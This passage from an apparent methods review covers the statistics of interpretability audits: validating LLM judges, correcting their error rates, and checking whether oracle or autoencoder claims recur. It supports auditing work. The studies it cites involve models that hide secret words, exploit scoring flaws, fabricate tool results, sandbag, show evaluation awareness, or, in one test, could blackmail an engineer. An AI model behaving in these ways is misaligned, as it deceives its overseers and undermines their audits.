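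Splitting a test by concept leaves fewer samples for each one, so chance can produce differences that look like blind spots. If a tool had a true sensitivity of 40% for each of 20 concepts and researchers tested each concept ten times, about one of the 20 would be expected to score 10% or lower by luck alone. Torrielli and colleagues used 300 samples per word, which is enough to avoid this. On Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval is about 78% to 87% for "moon" and 9% to 16% for "rock", so chance in the choice of messages can't account for the gap.

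Negative cases are easier to collect in bulk, at least for tools that produce free-form descriptions. One description of an innocent model can reveal a false alarm for any of the 20 words, so the same 300 descriptions test all 20. A tool that answers questions needs a separate run for each question that names a concept.

All these intervals assume that the cases are independent, but samples from the same target model are not. If the 6,000 samples for Qwen3-8B were independent, the pooled sensitivity of 40.2% would be accurate to within about one percentage point. But they cover only 20 words, with one model per word. Treating those 20 as the sample widens the interval to roughly 30% to 50%. Similarly, 300 clean answers from one innocent model provide much evidence about that model but little about innocent models in general. The narrow interval for "rock" applies only to one copy of Qwen3-8B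 and to messages like those in the test. The 300 samples count as a single case when used as evidence about other copies that hide the same word.

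## Checking the scorer against human judgement

A tool's measured error rate depends on who or what scored its answers. In the secret-word test, a program searched the output for one of 20 words, which left little room for error. Few claims can be checked this simply, so researchers usually rely on a statistical metric, human raters or a language model acting as judge. All three make mistakes, and a reader who sees only the error rate can't separate the scorer's mistakes from the tool's.

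### Metrics for neuron labels

An image-recognition network might have a neuron that responds only to dogs. A researcher has 100,000 images, 50 of which show dogs. To score a label for this neuron, the researcher needs two lists with one entry per image. One records whether the image activates the neuron, and the other whether the label applies to the image. A metric turns the two lists into a single score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 earlier evaluation methods fit this scheme, although they look very different, and compared 18 metrics within it.

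They then ran two tests of the metrics themselves. Each test damages a correct label in a known way and checks whether the score drops. The *Missing Labels Test* deletes a random half of the entries where the label applies. For the dog neuron, this leaves about 25 of the 50 dogs, as if the label were too narrow, like "black dog". The *Extra Labels Test* adds the label to random images until it applies to about twice as many, so it covers the 50 dogs and 50 other images, as if it were too broad, like "dog or fox". A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests.

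The table shows what happens to the dog neuron's score under seven common metrics.

| Metric | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99975 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

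Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that the label covers, so making the label too broad can't lower it. In the most common human evaluation, raters see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the dog neuron. Precision is the share of the images covered by the label that activate the neuron, and it favors labels that are too narrow. Researchers who generate test inputs from the label risk this bias, because the label "black dog" would never lead them to generate a white one.

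Accuracy fails both tests because almost all of the 100,000 images neither show a dog nor activate the neuron, and those images dominate the score. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive images. It falls when dog labels are missing, but 50 wrong labels among the 99,950 inactive images hardly affect it. AUROC fails the Extra Labels Test for the same reason. In simulations, every metric except recall passed that test for concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs, so the failures come mostly from concepts being rare. Sparse autoencoder features rarely activate by design, which makes these metrics particularly unsuitable for them.

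Five metrics passed both tests: correlation, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either), cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation passed only on a representative sample. It failed the Extra Labels Test on samples like OpenAI's, which are half top-activating inputs and half random ones, because such samples make correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain why Huang and colleagues found so many poor labels among the highest-scoring ones.

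A second experiment used neurons whose function is known, such as those in a network's final layer that each represent one class of image. The researchers measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on the half-random sample. This supports the two tests, which are otherwise rather artificial, but passing them is only a minimum requirement. The tests also depend on a correct list of the images to which the label applies, which somebody has to produce.

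### Errors by human raters

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk mislabel images. They chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers label each of 300 images. About 13% of the labels were wrong.

An error rate of 13% might be tolerable for a common concept, but it is far too high for a rare one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and one worker labels each image. The workers would correctly mark 87 lizards and wrongly mark 1,287 other images, so only 6% of the marked images would show a lizard. Even a label that described its neuron perfectly would score badly against the workers' marks.

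Asking more workers helps, but two may not be enough when the concept is rare. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If the concept is present in 1% of images, two workers who both say "yes" raise its probability to only 31%, and three raise it to 75%. This calculation assumes that the workers make mistakes independently, which they won't if the image shows a salamander that many people would take for a lizard.

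The researchers reduced the cost in two ways. First, they used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to choose images likely to contain the concept, then weighted the results to correct for this selection. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. Second, they used SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability in Bayes' rule, which cut the cost by roughly another factor of five. The final study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs and cost $720.

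The study then compared five labeling methods, first with SigLIP as an automated scorer and then with human raters. When the human scores used the same starting probability for every image, the two rankings were identical for one network. For the other, the best and worst methods were the same, but one method rose from fourth to second. Agreement was closer when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, but that comparison is partly circular because SigLIP helped produce the human scores.

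People can also do well on a test of explanations without using the explanations. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two partly covered images would activate a unit more strongly. Workers who saw pictures of what the unit responds to were right 66% to 68% of the time, and workers who saw no such pictures were right 60% of the time. The pictures therefore added six to eight percentage points, not the 16 to 18 that a comparison with random guessing would suggest. Any study that asks people to use explanations needs a comparison group that gets none. The researchers also mixed in questions with obvious answers and excluded workers who failed criteria set in advance.

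### Validating a language-model judge

An NLA can produce thousands of paragraph-long explanations for one study, far more than people can check. Researchers therefore use a language model as a judge to decide whether each explanation, or each claim within it, fits a given description. People then need to label only enough cases to measure the judge's errors.

Those cases must include enough positives. If 2% of explanations mention testing, a random sample of 200 contains about four that do, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. Sampling more heavily from the explanations that the judge flagged can supply more positives, but it inflates the sensitivity estimate unless the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

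Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 explanations. Of those, 74 are real positives, and the judge misses 8 others, so its sensitivity is 74/82, or 90%. If two people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged explanations, they should find about 62 positives in the first group and one in the second. Calculating sensitivity directly from these counts gives 62/63, or 98%, which is too high because the sample includes a much smaller share of the unflagged explanations. Each labeled explanation represents 1.2 explanations in the full set if it was flagged and 8.8 if it wasn't, and weighting by these numbers brings the estimate back to about 90%. The estimate still depends heavily on a few cases. If the unflagged group contained two positives instead of one, it would fall to about 81%. Adding cases from a source where the concept is known to be common, such as models with a planted secret, partly avoids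 this problem, provided those cases resemble the ones the judge will see in use.

At least two people should label every case without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. They also shouldn't know which tool wrote an explanation or whether the prompt was a test, because they might then read the answer they expect into an ambiguous sentence. How often they agree shows how clearly the concept is defined. If careful people agree on only 85% of cases, a judge that agrees with one of them 85% of the time may be as good as a person, and further tuning would only teach it that person's habits. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human labellers don't disagree or that a rule fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. The rule can be as simple as asking a third person.

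Raw agreement can be misleading for rare concepts. Two people who each picked 5% of the cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time, mostly on negatives. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 97% gives a kappa of 0.94 if half of the cases are positive, but only 0.68 if 5% are. Reporting the full two-by-two table of human labels against the judge's verdicts is even clearer, because readers can then calculate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

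Researchers can't measure a judge's errors on the same cases they used to tune it. They normally revise the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes, and each revision fits the instructions more closely to those examples. The final figures should come from labeled cases that nobody consulted during tuning. If a researcher changes the instructions again after seeing the test results, the test cases become tuning data too.

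### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once researchers know a judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, they can correct the total it reports. The formulas use *specificity*, which is the share of negatives that the judge leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-alarm rate. If θ is the true rate of positives, *q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ is its specificity, then the share of cases it flags is

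*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from the study of imperfect screening tests:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of explanations, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. Counting confirms this. Of 1,000 explanations, about 82 are positive, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 918, or 46, which brings the total to 120. The formula corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which 46 of the 120 flags are wrong.

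Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch happens at a true rate of (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is one third for this judge. The judge would therefore overstate the rate of any concept that occurs in less than a third of cases, as most concepts that matter for safety do.

The corrected rate also has a wider margin of error than the raw one, because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are themselves estimates. With *n* judged cases, *m*₀ labeled negatives and *m*₁ labeled positives, its variance is approximately

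[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

If the judge examined 1,000 explanations and people labeled 100 negatives and 100 positives, the 95% interval around 8.2% runs from about 3% to 13%. Running the judge on a million explanations would only reduce the margin from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labeled negatives. Labeling 150 negatives and 50 positives instead would reduce it to 4.5 points with no extra work. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the judge's errors on those to decide how to divide the rest between the two.

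When a concept is rare, correcting for the scorer's errors can reduce its estimated rate to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. The study reported zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of a set, because the corrected rate would have been negative. Such a zero shows only that the judge flagged no more pairs than would be expected from false alarms alone. With three errors in 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. If the judge flagged 5% of a set, the corrected rate would be 2.2% assuming a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, about 5% assuming 0.7%, and zero assuming 9%.

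The formula works even when researchers deliberately include extra positives in the sample, because it uses separate error rates for positives and negatives. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labeled sample as on the cases it is later applied to. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail when researchers compare two systems. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. A small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator.

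In Fiedler's example, language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, one judge had a *J* of 0.64 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, which is close enough to treat them alike. In biology, the same judge had a *J* of 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. In one biology case, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system before comparing them, and treating every estimate with caution when *J* is low. Other correction methods work better with weak judges, but they generally need human labels for every system.

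The same problem could affect comparisons between explanation tools. Lek and colleagues relied on one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for all their confabulation rates. They required it to quote the source for every claim it marked as supported or contradicted, which makes those verdicts easy to audit, but an "unsupported" verdict has no passage to quote. They report no comparison with human labels and list their reliance on automated judgements as a limitation.

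Moderate judge errors wouldn't change its main result much. If the judge caught 95% of the bad claims and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, the true rate of bad claims for the NLA on Gemma-3-27B would be 78%, compared with the measured 76.3%. The comparison between training methods is less secure. On Qwen2.5-7B, the modified method lowered the measured rate from 83.7% to 71.9%, but it also produced explanations with fewer writing defects, which may change how the judge rates them. If three quarters of the claims were bad under both methods, a judge that caught 16 percentage points fewer of them in the clearer text would explain the whole gap. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but a few hundred human labels for each method would settle the question.

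### The grader for test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one of their judges against people. The judge read an NLA explanation and decided whether it suggested that the model was aware of being tested. The hard part was separating explanations that mention a test from those that only describe a task's format. The phrase "this is a safety evaluation context" counted as awareness, as did a mention of question conventions in the style of MMLU, a well-known benchmark, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Counting the MMLU mention is reasonable but open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that a state may register only benchmark formatting. People who apply the same rule will agree with the judge on such cases, so their agreement can't show whether the rule is right.

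Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and 97% of their grades matched the grader's, leaving five or six disagreements. They don't report how many of the 186 were positive, how many disagreements were misses and how many were false alarms, or how often the two people agreed with each other. Suppose 20 explanations were positive and there were six disagreements. The grader's sensitivity would be 70% if all six were misses, but 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, if all six were false alarms.

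The false-alarm rate is critical because the study counted a transcript as aware if the grader flagged any of its 50 explanations, each for a randomly chosen token. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate *f* per explanation, the rate for a whole transcript is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. A rate of 0.1% per explanation gives about 5% per transcript, 1% gives about 39%, and 3.6% gives about 84%. The check on 186 explanations can't distinguish between these rates. Even with 166 negatives and no false alarms, it would have ruled out only rates above about 1.8%.

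The control group of 50 Claude Code transcripts is better evidence because it tests the verbalizer, the grader and the 50-token rule together. It produced two false alarms, a rate of 4% per transcript. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about 0.08% per explanation, and even the top of the 95% interval, 14% per transcript, corresponds to 0.3%. Independent errors at a rate of 1% per explanation would have caused false alarms in about 20 of the 50 transcripts, so a rate that high is very unlikely.

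But the errors were probably not independent. Both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, and many explanations of such a conversation might mention testing. Clustered false alarms affect fewer transcripts, so the calculation that assumes independence gives the worst case for any given false-alarm rate per explanation. Clustering also means that the 4% depends on what those particular conversations were about. If a tenth of the transcripts in another set were about designing evaluations, the false-alarm rate there could be 10% or more. The study's 5% reporting threshold leaves very little margin for such variation.

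If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of explanations, requiring two flagged explanations instead of one would cut the share of transcripts wrongly flagged from 39% to 9%. It would help much less when a conversation is full of talk about evaluations, and it would cause more misses. The existing rule already misses cases. On the test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, more transcripts contained an open remark about being tested than the NLA measure flagged. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling, because the remark is a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If it took up 1% of the response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

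Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They also support the measure with experiments that vary how test-like a prompt is. Their caution is right, but a comparison is sound only if false alarms are about equally common on both sides, which we can't tell from the overall agreement figure. It would be more useful to have people read all 50 explanations for each transcript and label the transcript as a whole, for a hundred or more transcripts of each type. That would measure the error rate of the quantity the study reports, without assuming independence.

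### The grader for audit reports

The same study used another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, to grade reports written by AI agents. Each agent had investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The judge decided whether each report had found the root cause, which was that the model knew about these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, and then froze the instructions and applied them to every report.

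Freezing the instructions prevented anyone from later adjusting them to favour a preferred result. But the revisions had continued until the grader agreed with human judgement on the 22 reports, so that agreement can't be used to estimate its accuracy on other reports. Even a perfect score on 22 fresh reports would have ruled out only error rates above about 13%. The 97% agreement on test awareness is more informative, despite its gaps, because it shows how often the grader and the researchers differed.

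One of the revisions also favoured a particular kind of evidence. The researchers started from an earlier grader that they thought gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internal states rather than its training data, so they added a clause to credit such reports. The change may well have been correct. But agents with an NLA are the most likely to submit that kind of evidence, and the study's main comparison was between agents with and without an NLA. If the new clause made the grader give too much credit to reports that quote NLA explanations, it would raise the success rate only for agents with an NLA.

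Fiedler found that a comparison can favor the wrong group in this situation. The remedy is to take fresh reports from both groups, remove any statement of which tools the agent had, and have two people grade them without seeing the grader's verdicts. References to NLA explanations will often reveal the group anyway, so the two people need a written standard for how much such evidence proves. The grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate should then be reported separately for each group.

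## Testing whether a claim recurs

Error rates describe a tool's performance on other claims. An auditor can also test a new claim directly by changing part of the procedure and checking whether the claim recurs. The auditor can sample another answer from the tool, read the neighbouring tokens, reword the question, retrain the tool or use a different one. Each check can expose only the errors that come from what it changes. For example, sampling again can expose an error caused by the random choice of words, but not one the tool learned in training.

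### Asking again

A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so an oracle can answer the same question about the same activation differently each time. In the secret-word test, Torrielli and colleagues kept the most common of *k* = 20 answers. The *agreement* is that answer's share of the *k* answers. In one sample from a model hiding "blue", 75% of the answers were the correct word. In another, the most common answer was wrong, and its agreement was only 10%.

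Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat itself, not how likely it is to be right. Adjusting the *temperature* *T*, which controls how random the draws are, can bring the two closer. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer has a probability of 70% and the only alternative has 30% at *T* = 1, the split becomes 94% to 6% at *T* = 0.3 and 60% to 40% at *T* = 2. The oracle repeats itself far more at 0.3 than at 2, but it has no more information about the activation.

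Torrielli and colleagues measured the mismatch as *expected calibration error*, where zero is perfect. They sorted answers into ten bands by agreement, took the gap between average agreement and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
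| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.3 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.117 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 1.75 | not run | 0.097 | 0.040 | not run |
| 2.0 | not run | 0.077 | 0.050 | not run |

At a temperature of 0.3, the answers agree whether they are right or wrong. The Gemma-2-9B oracle was right in only 22% of samples at that setting, but its average agreement was about 83%, an estimate that assumes agreement exceeded accuracy in every band. At the best temperature for each oracle, the calibration error falls to between 0.04 and 0.12.

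That temperature ranges from 1.0 to 2.0, so an auditor needs a way to find it. Torrielli and colleagues take a few secret words they already know and choose the temperature at which average agreement on those words is closest to accuracy. Five known words brought the error on the remaining words close to the best available. The gain can be small. On Gemma-3-27B, the error was 0.124 with five known words, compared with 0.135 when no known words were used and the temperature was left at its default of 1.0. An auditor without known cases can reasonably use 1.0.

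The best-calibrated temperature can be worse for choosing which answers to check first. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.08, but AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 and accuracy from 23% to 17%. The lower temperature ranks the answers better, although its percentages are much too high.

The number of draws also matters, because agreement among *k* draws can't fall below 1/*k*. Three answers that all differ still count as 33% agreement. Calibration error on the four oracles was 0.22 to 0.31 with three draws and 0.07 to 0.13 with ten. Going from ten to twenty draws reduced the error for three of the oracles and slightly increased it for the fourth. Even twenty draws give only a rough estimate for one claim. If 12 of 20 answers agree, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

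*Building Better Activation Oracles* samples ten answers to each secret-word question and keeps an answer only if at least eight agree. Accuracy is 46.6% without this filter and 94.3% among the answers that pass, but only 19.4% pass. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right. Without it, about 466 would be right, so the filter discards about 283 correct answers, roughly a third of everything it rejects. Failing the filter is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

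For 44% to 64% of the samples in Torrielli and colleagues' test, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 answers named the secret word. A forced choice from the word list still identified the word in 23% to 30% of those samples, compared with 5% by chance.

An auditor can also vary the strength of the injected activation instead of the random draw. Torrielli and colleagues scaled it by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and took the oracle's top-scoring answer each time. An oracle that reads an activation clearly should give the same word at all five strengths. Agreement across strengths had an AUROC of 0.76 on Qwen3-8B, 0.73 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.68 on Gemma-3-27B, but 0.495 on Gemma-2-9B, which is no better than chance. The agreement score can take only five values and was badly calibrated on every model, with errors of 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers still consider it useful as a yes-or-no check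 of stability. That seems right only for an oracle on which someone has already tested the check, because an auditor using Gemma-2-9B would also see stable and unstable answers and have no reason to suspect that the difference was meaningless.

An auditor using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to compare claims within paragraphs, and the result depends on what counts as the same claim. In Lek and colleagues' example about a performer's real name, one explanation gave three different invented names. A strict comparison would reject all three names and keep the correct claim that the passage gives somebody's full name. A loose comparison that checked only whether each version named a person would count the invented names as agreement.

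### Reading neighbouring tokens

Checking whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens can expose errors that repeated draws from one activation can't, such as a stray pattern in that activation that the verbalizer misreads every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and the researchers give them more weight in their audits. They tested the link between recurrence and truth only for claims about the input text.

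Some of this effect may come from the difference between themes and details. Themes are more often true than details, and they probably also recur more, since a passage about Korean history keeps that theme at every token. Suppose that half of all claims are themes, of which 90% are true and 80% recur, and half are details, of which 30% are true and 20% recur, with no relation between recurrence and truth within either group. Then 78% of recurring claims would be true, compared with 42% of the others, even though a recurring detail, such as a name, would be no more likely to be true than any other detail. Comparing recurring details only with details that don't recur would show how much more often the recurring ones are true.

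A recurring claim is more convincing when similar claims don't recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA explanations mentioned the new language well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer simply tended to mention foreign languages, it would have mentioned the others too.

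A true claim may also appear at only one place. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared two kinds of hidden information in Qwen3-8B, a secret word and fabrications. To collect fabrications, they gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a fact or status without admitting it. NLA descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else, but they were about equally likely to mention fabrication at any point in a fabricated passage. A rule that accepts only claims found at more than half of ten neighbouring tokens would work for the fabrications but reject many correct reports of the secret word.

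The same difference appeared when Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of *w* neighbouring tokens and described the average. Averaging reduces information present at a single token to 1/*w* of its original strength but preserves information present at all of them. Wider averages made the secret word steadily harder to find, but made fabrications easier to find until the window extended beyond the fabricated passage.

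An auditor should therefore decide where a claim ought to recur before looking, even when the conclusion will rest on the claim's absence. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool's answer of 492, NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the absence of such references at earlier tokens that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on the NLA not having missed a plan at those tokens.

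Activations at neighbouring tokens are also far from independent, because they reflect nearly the same preceding text. A passage that causes the verbalizer to produce a wrong explanation at one token will often cause the same error at the next. Ten matching explanations from neighbouring tokens are therefore much weaker evidence than ten from unrelated passages.

### Rewording the question

An oracle's answer can come from the question instead of the activation, and rewording the question can expose this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered test scores by about 10%. For one test of whether a model deliberately underperformed, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The first question assumes that there was a reason worth reporting, and the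 second also supplies a motive that the oracle only has to confirm. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

The researchers think these oracles' minimal training recipe made the problem worse, but yes-or-no questions cause trouble with other oracles too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and AUROC varied less with the wording than accuracy did.

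Asking the opposite question can reveal whether an oracle defaults to one answer. An auditor has little reason to believe an oracle that answers "No" both to "Is the assistant being sycophantic?" and to "Is the assistant being sincere?" Such an oracle could still score well on the first question alone if the assistant was sincere in most of the test cases.

Averaging the scores from both orders of a two-option question, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does for "evaluation" and "deployment", can even remove one kind of bias. Let *m* be the oracle's preference for "evaluation" apart from order, and let *b* be its extra preference for whichever word comes last. The difference between the scores for "evaluation" and "deployment" is then

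*d*₁ = *m* + *b* when "evaluation" comes last, and *d*₂ = *m* − *b* when it comes first.

The average of *d*₁ and *d*₂ is *m*. If *d*₁ is 1.5 and *d*₂ is −0.5, the oracle's answer changes with the order, but the average still favours "evaluation" by 0.5. That lean may come from the activation, or the oracle may assign "evaluation" a higher probability whatever activation it is given. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor has to ask both versions of the question about activations from ordinary conversations and check whether *m* is lower there.

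Rewording a question is useful only if it changes what the question assumes. "What is the secret word?" and "Name the hidden word" both assume that there is one. For a claim that the model represents a user as Russian, a better set of questions would include a neutral one about the user's background and one about a different nationality. If the oracle also answers "yes" when asked whether the same user is French, its "yes" to Russian is very weak evidence. This test doesn't apply to an NLA, which takes no question.

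### Retraining the tool

Some errors are specific to one trained copy of a tool. Checking a claim across different draws, tokens and wordings may not reveal them, because every check uses the same copy. One way to test for them is to train another copy from a different starting point and see whether the claim recurs.

An NLA's starting point includes the Claude-written summaries that both its halves first train on. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) altered these summaries for NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. The NLAs were fairly robust to irrelevant statements and to changes in the summaries' overall sentiment. After further training, an NLA that started on entirely implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but the share of its statements that were plausible had risen only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In NLAs that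 started on plausible statements, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6%.

"Plausible" here means objectively true of the world, so 7.6% is not the share of claims that were right about a given activation. The result is still worrying because it shows that a reconstructor can accurately rebuild activations from a verbalizer's false statements. An NLA's output therefore depends partly on its first training texts, and accurate reconstruction doesn't correct their influence. The experiment used a small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

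Two NLAs trained on the same summaries can share all of the summary writer's habits, so a retraining check should change the summaries as well as the random seed. If a different model writes the second set under different instructions, a claim that appears in both NLAs' outputs is unlikely to come from one writer's habits.

Changing only the seed is still worthwhile because training has a large random component. Bazzani and Mossing trained three copies of each NLA design, but didn't use the fabrication test to compare designs because its results varied so much between seeds. An auditor who has only one NLA may therefore find or miss a fabrication because of the seed.

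Explanations from equally informative NLAs can also contain very different amounts of unsupported detail. Lek and colleagues retrained the NLA for Gemma-3-12B using Anthropic's general method. A reader model identified properties of the source text with 84.7% accuracy from the explanations of Anthropic's NLA and 84.2% from those of the new one. Unsupported and contradicted claims made up 67.5% of the text in Anthropic's explanations and 44.2% in the new ones. A detail that appears in only one NLA's explanations deserves much less trust than a theme that appears in both.

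This check will often take too much compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Comparing versions saved at different points in one training run takes less compute and can serve as a substitute. In their audit of a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, mentions of those flaws spiked about halfway through NLA training, for reasons they don't understand. A claim that appears only during such a spike would need other support.

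Saved versions share the same starting summaries, so comparing them can't expose errors that came from those summaries. True claims can also fade as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, NLA descriptions got worse at revealing a book's historical period while reconstruction kept improving.

### Using a different tool

A second tool that works differently can catch errors that every copy of the first would make. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA explanations with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found strong agreement overall. They add that the agreement is hard to measure precisely because NLA claims are often more specific than the features.

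That difference limits what the agreement can confirm. Suppose an NLA claims that a text mentions King Jungjong, and an SAE feature for Korean history is active. The feature would be active if the text mentioned Jungjong, another king or no king at all. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds of a claim by the ratio

*P*(feature active | claim true) / *P*(feature active | claim false)

Among texts already known to be about Korean history, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. The feature supports the theme of Korean history but adds almost no evidence for the name Jungjong. A study that counted the Jungjong claim as "supported by an SAE feature" would make the NLA's details look more reliable than they are.

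A narrower feature can provide stronger evidence. In the rigged calculation, the NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. SAE features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. The researchers also estimated how much each feature contributed to the final answer, and the early answer contributed more than the tool's result did. The features match the specific number in the claim, and few rival explanations would predict them at that point in the text.

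The lack of a matching feature is weaker evidence against a claim. In the model trained to exploit scoring flaws, SAE features matched individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general idea that these habits exploited known flaws. The NLA's output did include that idea, correctly, since the model's training had included documents about the flaws. The SAE was trained on general data without those documents, and apparently had no feature for the idea.

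The second tool can also come from a different base model. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a LessWrong forum post, uses a linear map to convert directions in Qwen2.5's activations into directions in Gemma-3's. A verbalizer built for Gemma-3 then described SAE features from Qwen2.5, and its descriptions reliably tracked what the features meant. This suggests that a verbalizer needn't be a copy of the model it describes. If the method also works for whole activations, auditors could get a second description from a separately trained model with much less compute than training another NLA would take.

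### When all the checks share an error

In an invented example, an auditor studies a model that sorts a company's mail. At the end of a genuine bank letter, the model's activation encodes that the letter is from a bank, but nothing about fraud. Almost all the bank letters in the verbalizer's training summaries were scams, so the verbalizer has learned to describe such activations as "the model suspects a phishing attempt".

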